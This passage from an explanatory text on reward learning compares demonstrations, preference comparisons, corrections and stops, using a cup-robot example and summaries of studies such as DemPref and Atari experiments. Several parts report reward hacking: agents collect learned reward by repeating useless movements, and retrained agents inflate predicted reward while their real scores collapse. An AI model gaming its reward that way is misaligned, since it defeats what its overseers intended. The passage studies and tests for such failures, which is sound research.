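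*MAVRL* (2026) maps what each kind of input teaches an agent about a small grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated paths but left it unclear over large areas. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes gave a high reward to squares that agents only passed through often. Ratings identified the goal and little else. Stopping the agent showed which areas were bad but not where to go. A reward model trained on all four kinds of input came close to the true reward.

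Lazzati and Metelli describe combining feedback as an intersection: each piece of feedback fits a set of possible rewards, and only the rewards in every set remain. If the cup robot's owner demonstrates the long route, w is at least 2. Accepting a detour of four extra steps raises the minimum to 4, and refusing one of six extra steps means that w is at most 6. But if the owner presses the wrong key on the last question, the robot concludes that w is at least 6, which rules out 5, and no later answer can restore it. Multiplying probabilities is safer, because later answers can outweigh a mistake.

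Some methods convert one kind of input into another so that a single model can learn from both. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) builds preference pairs from corrections and uses them to learn a value function. If the owner takes over beside the laptop, that could then count as an answer given without being asked.

### Why demonstrations usually come first

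The usual order is to learn from demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) reports that this works well in practice, although it is unclear how to add other information, such as a demonstration of what not to do.

One reason for the order is that comparisons are useful only if the clips show behavior worth comparing. If the robot has never left the counter, every pair of clips shows it fumbling there. Another is that the robot can use a demonstration to choose its questions, whereas an owner who gets no explanation can't tell what the robot still doesn't know and so can't choose a demonstration to address it.

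Bıyık and colleagues turned the second reason into a theorem, which states that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. The proof is sound for a single question but weaker for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning ahead, and the best next question may not be the first question in the best series. In simulations of four tasks, with one perfect demonstration and 15 answers, demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving out the demonstration was far worse than using it after the questions.

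### DemPref: refining a demonstration with questions

The method in that paper, DemPref, has three steps:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The software turns them into a starting probability for every reward it considers.
3. The robot chooses questions by information gain and updates the probabilities after each answer, until no question is worth the person's effort.

Suppose the cup robot considers three values of w equally likely: 0, 3 and 8. With β = 1 and the two earlier routes, a demonstration of the long route changes their probabilities to 6%, 40% and 54%. Asking the owner to compare those routes would have yielded 0.50 bits of information about w before the demonstration, but would yield only 0.27 after it. Asking about a detour of six extra steps would yield 0.60 bits, because the answer helps distinguish w = 3 from w = 8, so the robot should ask that question.

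This example uses the full choice formula. DemPref takes a shortcut in step 2:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) exp( β Σ G(demonstration) )

The formula gives more weight to values of w under which the demonstration has a high return, but it doesn't divide by the sum over the routes the person could have taken instead. The long route returns 4 whatever w is, so without that division the cup robot would learn nothing about the laptop from the demonstration. The designer would have to describe the laptop with a feature that has a high value in the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop. DemPref's test tasks mostly used features of that sort.

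In simulation, a robot that began with one demonstration learned as much from 10 answers to preference queries as a robot without a demonstration learned from 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. But with the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because poor demonstrations led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong rewards.

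Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. They used either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 answers to questions, and judged the results in scenes that differed from the training scene. They significantly preferred the robot trained with both demonstrations and answers. Some robots trained only on demonstrations learned to avoid the block so strongly that they never tried to reach the goal when the block was nearer. However, participants did not find the combination easier to use.

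### When the demonstration points the wrong way

A starting probability based on a demonstration also reflects anything the person overlooked. In the earlier example with even odds on w = 0 and w = 5, an owner who forgot the laptop and demonstrated the short route lowered the probability of w = 5 to 5%. If the robot then asks about the two routes and the owner picks the long one, the probability rises only to 30%, instead of the 89% it would reach without the demonstration.

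In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues adjust what the robot learned from demonstrations before it asks any questions. Their software keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations handled consistently, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple, toward zero. This leaves the robot most uncertain about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically targets them. Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the recovered reward over the standard method by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten.

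Twelve people then answered questions with and without the repair, and with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. The repair and the sentence each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the researchers gave the software the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, when the software wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, it lost what the demonstrations had taught until new answers replaced it.

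Naming the feature also had a drawback in simulation. When only one feature was neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. A person who considers only the laptop doesn't reveal how many extra steps the laptop is worth, which is the trade-off that w is meant to capture for the cup robot.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with preference comparisons to train agents that saw only the screen. The agent first learned to copy an expert's recorded play. It then practised using rewards from a model that learned from comparisons between clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. Throughout training, a margin term favoured the demonstrated actions, as in the system of Hester and colleagues. The full schedule had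 6,800 comparisons, and the others had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In most runs, software made the comparisons using the game's score.

| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | No progress without them |
| Hero | Without them, extra comparisons didn't help |
| Q\*bert | About 1,100 comparisons with them beat 6,800 without |
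| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful, because the expert played rather poorly |

The researchers chose Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero because these games are hard to explore. An agent that explores at random produces clips too similar for comparisons to teach it much. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure copying in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat it in seven games. In Pong and Enduro the agent surpassed human play, which even perfect copying couldn't have done.

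The software also generated comparisons without human labels by assuming that any clip from the expert was better than a clip from the early agent. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It hurt performance in Breakout because the expert didn't use the game's best trick, sending the ball through a tunnel behind the wall.

People's answers gave better results than the software's only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. These answers created spots where the agent could collect learned reward by repeating useless movements, much like the robot that earned praise by pacing. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised dying, which doesn't lower the game score. Each combination of game and schedule had only one run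 with human answers, so small differences mean little.

### Which input teaches more?

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave the average true reward of a group of similar situations. The ten tasks mostly involved simulated walking robots and driving. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 examples and then used those models to train agents.

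Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in every part of this range. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did better on a swimming task. But a description that contains the average true reward comes close to giving the agent the answer, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people. Nobody would supply 10,000 demonstrations either. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons have no special advantage as training data, but it provides little evidence about which kind of feedback makes the best use of a person's time.

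Averaging the reward models' predictions across all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one running task, but did no better than a typical single kind on a walking task. In a simple average, a bad model's predictions dilute a good one's, and weighting each model by its confidence didn't reliably solve this.

### A proof in favour of comparisons

In July 2026, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. They treat every input as a statement that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

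w · ( Φ(better) − Φ(worse) ) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of the reward's weights, and Φ is the sum of the features along a trajectory. A demonstration indicates that the demonstrated trajectory is better than every alternative from the same start. A correction indicates that one trajectory is better than another from the same start, and a stop indicates that halting is better than continuing. Comparisons can express all these preferences and others, so they rule out at least as many rewards as the other kinds of feedback.

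In the cup robot example, comparisons can reveal more about w than demonstrations. Suppose the kitchen also has safe routes of eight and ten steps. With w = 5, the returns are 4 for the long route, 2 for the eight-step route, 1 for the short route and 0 for the ten-step route. A perfect demonstrator always takes the long route, which shows only that w is at least 2. Someone who answers comparisons can also rank the routes the demonstrator would never take. Preferring the eight-step route to the short route means that w is at least 4, and preferring the short route to the ten-step route means that w is at most 6.

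The proof assumes that the person can rank any pair without error. If the owner can't tell apart routes that differ by less than 2 points, they can't give either of those extra answers. The nearest pairs the owner can judge have detours of two and eight extra steps, so the range for w widens from 4–6 to 2–8. An owner who guesses on the closer pairs may exclude the true value.

The advantage of comparisons over corrections comes entirely from pairs of trips that begin in different places, such as one from the sink and one from the counter. These pairs are also awkward to judge. For a robot that always starts from the same square, unlimited corrections are as good as unlimited comparisons.

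The ranking changes when there are few inputs. On one small grid, Larian and colleagues measured the share of possible rewards that remained after 1 to 20 randomly chosen inputs. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget, and comparisons came close at 15 to 20 inputs. But the budget counts a demonstration and a comparison as one input each. If a demonstration takes as long as nine comparisons, two demonstrations should be measured against eighteen comparisons, and these left almost the same share.

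Their second theorem is probably more useful in practice. It shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fit several rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If no route through a kitchen passes the laptop, the owner's feedback there can't teach the robot about laptops. On 50 small grids with lava, an algorithm that chose both where to teach and what to ask brought the loss on ten unseen grids close to zero, while inputs spread at random left some loss. With random inputs, emergency stops worked better than comparisons, because people stop a robot just before the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch. The algorithm needs the true reward to make its choices, so an owner can't run it, but can still move the laptop between demonstrations.

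### One hour with the cup robot

Suppose the owner has an hour. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to compare clips of a second or two. Comparing two complete routes takes longer, so assume 20 seconds per answer, including the software's time to choose the question. Assume three minutes per demonstration, including time to refill the cup and reset the arm. No source gives either figure for such a robot. The owner could then give 20 demonstrations or 180 answers in the hour.

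The first demonstration takes three minutes, so it saves time only if it replaces more than nine questions. In the DemPref simulations it replaced between 10 and 25, with the lowest figure for the robot arm, so the owner should give one demonstration, though it may save little time. If each answer took four seconds, even 25 questions would take only 100 seconds, and it would be better to start with questions, as long as the robot can already plan sensible routes. An agent that explores at random, like the one in Montezuma's Revenge, needs the demonstration however quickly the owner answers.

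Further demonstrations in the same kitchen are a poor way to learn w. With w = 5 and β = 1, the owner takes the long route 95% of the time, so most demonstrations look the same. For choices of this kind, each observation adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate, where p is the probability of the choice. That is 0.045 for a demonstration and 0.197 for an answer about a detour of four or six extra steps. An hour of demonstrations would therefore give the robot about as much information about w as five such answers, which take less than two minutes. About 20 answers would reduce the standard error to 0.5, which is precise enough when detours differ by two steps.

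| Order | Purchase | Assumed time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One demonstration | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 20 chosen questions | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 20 supervised runs, with the laptop and other objects moved | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 30 random comparisons, kept for testing | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 5 | Reserve for whatever the runs reveal | – | 20 minutes |

The reserve might be used for a second demonstration if the robot handles the cup badly, or for more questions if it misjudges detours. If the owner has to take over, the correction addresses that failure directly, and the same run should be repeated afterward.

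Merker and colleagues also compared physical demand and overall workload between their participants and another group of 12 who had guided an arm by hand. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for demonstrating. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, wasn't statistically significant, so answering questions may be about as mentally tiring as demonstrating.

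### Five tests of the finished agent

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting comparisons kept out of training | A reward model that memorised its training answers | Errors about rare situations |
| Trials in new situations | A robot that learned one kitchen instead of the goal | A wrong goal that happens to work in the trials |
| Comparing reward functions | Training sessions that led to different goals | An error that both rewards contain |
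| Retraining from the learned reward | A reward that works only for the agent it grew up with | A wrong goal that any agent can learn |
| A second group of judges | One trainer's habits and slips | Mistakes that both groups make |

**Predicting comparisons** is the easiest test to run. The 30 random pairs in the budget are suitable because the robot didn't pick them. But if only three of them differ in how often the robot passes the laptop, a reward model with w = 0 could get the other 27 right and score 90%. The owner should therefore add some pairs that isolate each thing they care about, and report the score on those pairs separately. A good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In experiments by Metz and colleagues, reward models for all six kinds of feedback became better at predicting unseen examples, yet the agents trained on them differed widely.

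**Trials in new situations** test the behaviour itself. Moving the block exposed the arm that failed to reach for its goal, which a trial in the training scene might have missed. But 20 runs without a spill are compatible with a spill rate of up to about 14%, and a fault that occurs once in 50 runs has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in 20. The tester also has to choose the right changes to make. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that was meant to detect when an agent reached a goal block but had learned something else. Adding a second goal block distorted the model's predictions, but the agent still behaved well. If the world had contained an object that destroys the goal, the same reward model would have led the agent to that object, and the agent would have received no true reward.

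**Comparing reward functions** can expose such a problem before anyone runs the robot, but the results are easy to misread. In the same experiments by Metz and colleagues, a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a learned reward that correlated poorly with the true one, while a four-legged robot did badly with a reward that correlated well. Lazzati and Metelli suggest measuring the difference between rewards by the loss it causes in the intended use. Rewards with w = 30 and w = 300 look far apart, but they lead to the same route in any house where detours add fewer than 30 steps. An owner has no true reward to compare with, but can train two reward models on separate halves of their answers and look for kitchens where the models lead to different routes. Neither model will account for a laptop, though, if it appears in neither half.

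**Retraining** means freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. During ordinary training, people correct the reward as the agent finds its loopholes, so the reward only needs to be accurate in the situations that agent encounters. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards could not train a new agent, and that how badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories in its training data. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same failure in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their scores collapsed.

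The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that new agents did nearly as well as possible with repaired rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and a simulated pandemic. When the glucose agent trained for much longer than the original had, its performance deteriorated, which looks like over-optimisation. The training length should therefore be recorded with any reward that passes. Retraining won't reveal that a reward leaves out the laptop, because the new robot will learn to take the short route as reliably as the old one did.

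A second group of judges can notice what the trainers overlooked. The 15 people who trained the real arm also judged it, so their ratings show whether they got what they wanted, but they may have overlooked the same things both times. Suppose a trainer and a second judge each miss a given fault 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. But when the fault involves the laptop and the camera angle hides it, both miss the fault every time, and adding more judges who watch the same video won't help.

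The second group should therefore see different evidence from the trainers, such as another camera angle, the full run instead of a clip, or the kitchen itself. The user studies of explanations found that people's satisfaction is an unreliable guide to what they have understood, so it is better to ask the judges to look for faults than to ask whether they like the robot. Some errors will still remain because everyone shares them. To catch those, the owner needs measurements that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as how much coffee is left in the cup and how close it came to the laptop, but someone has to think of taking those measurements.
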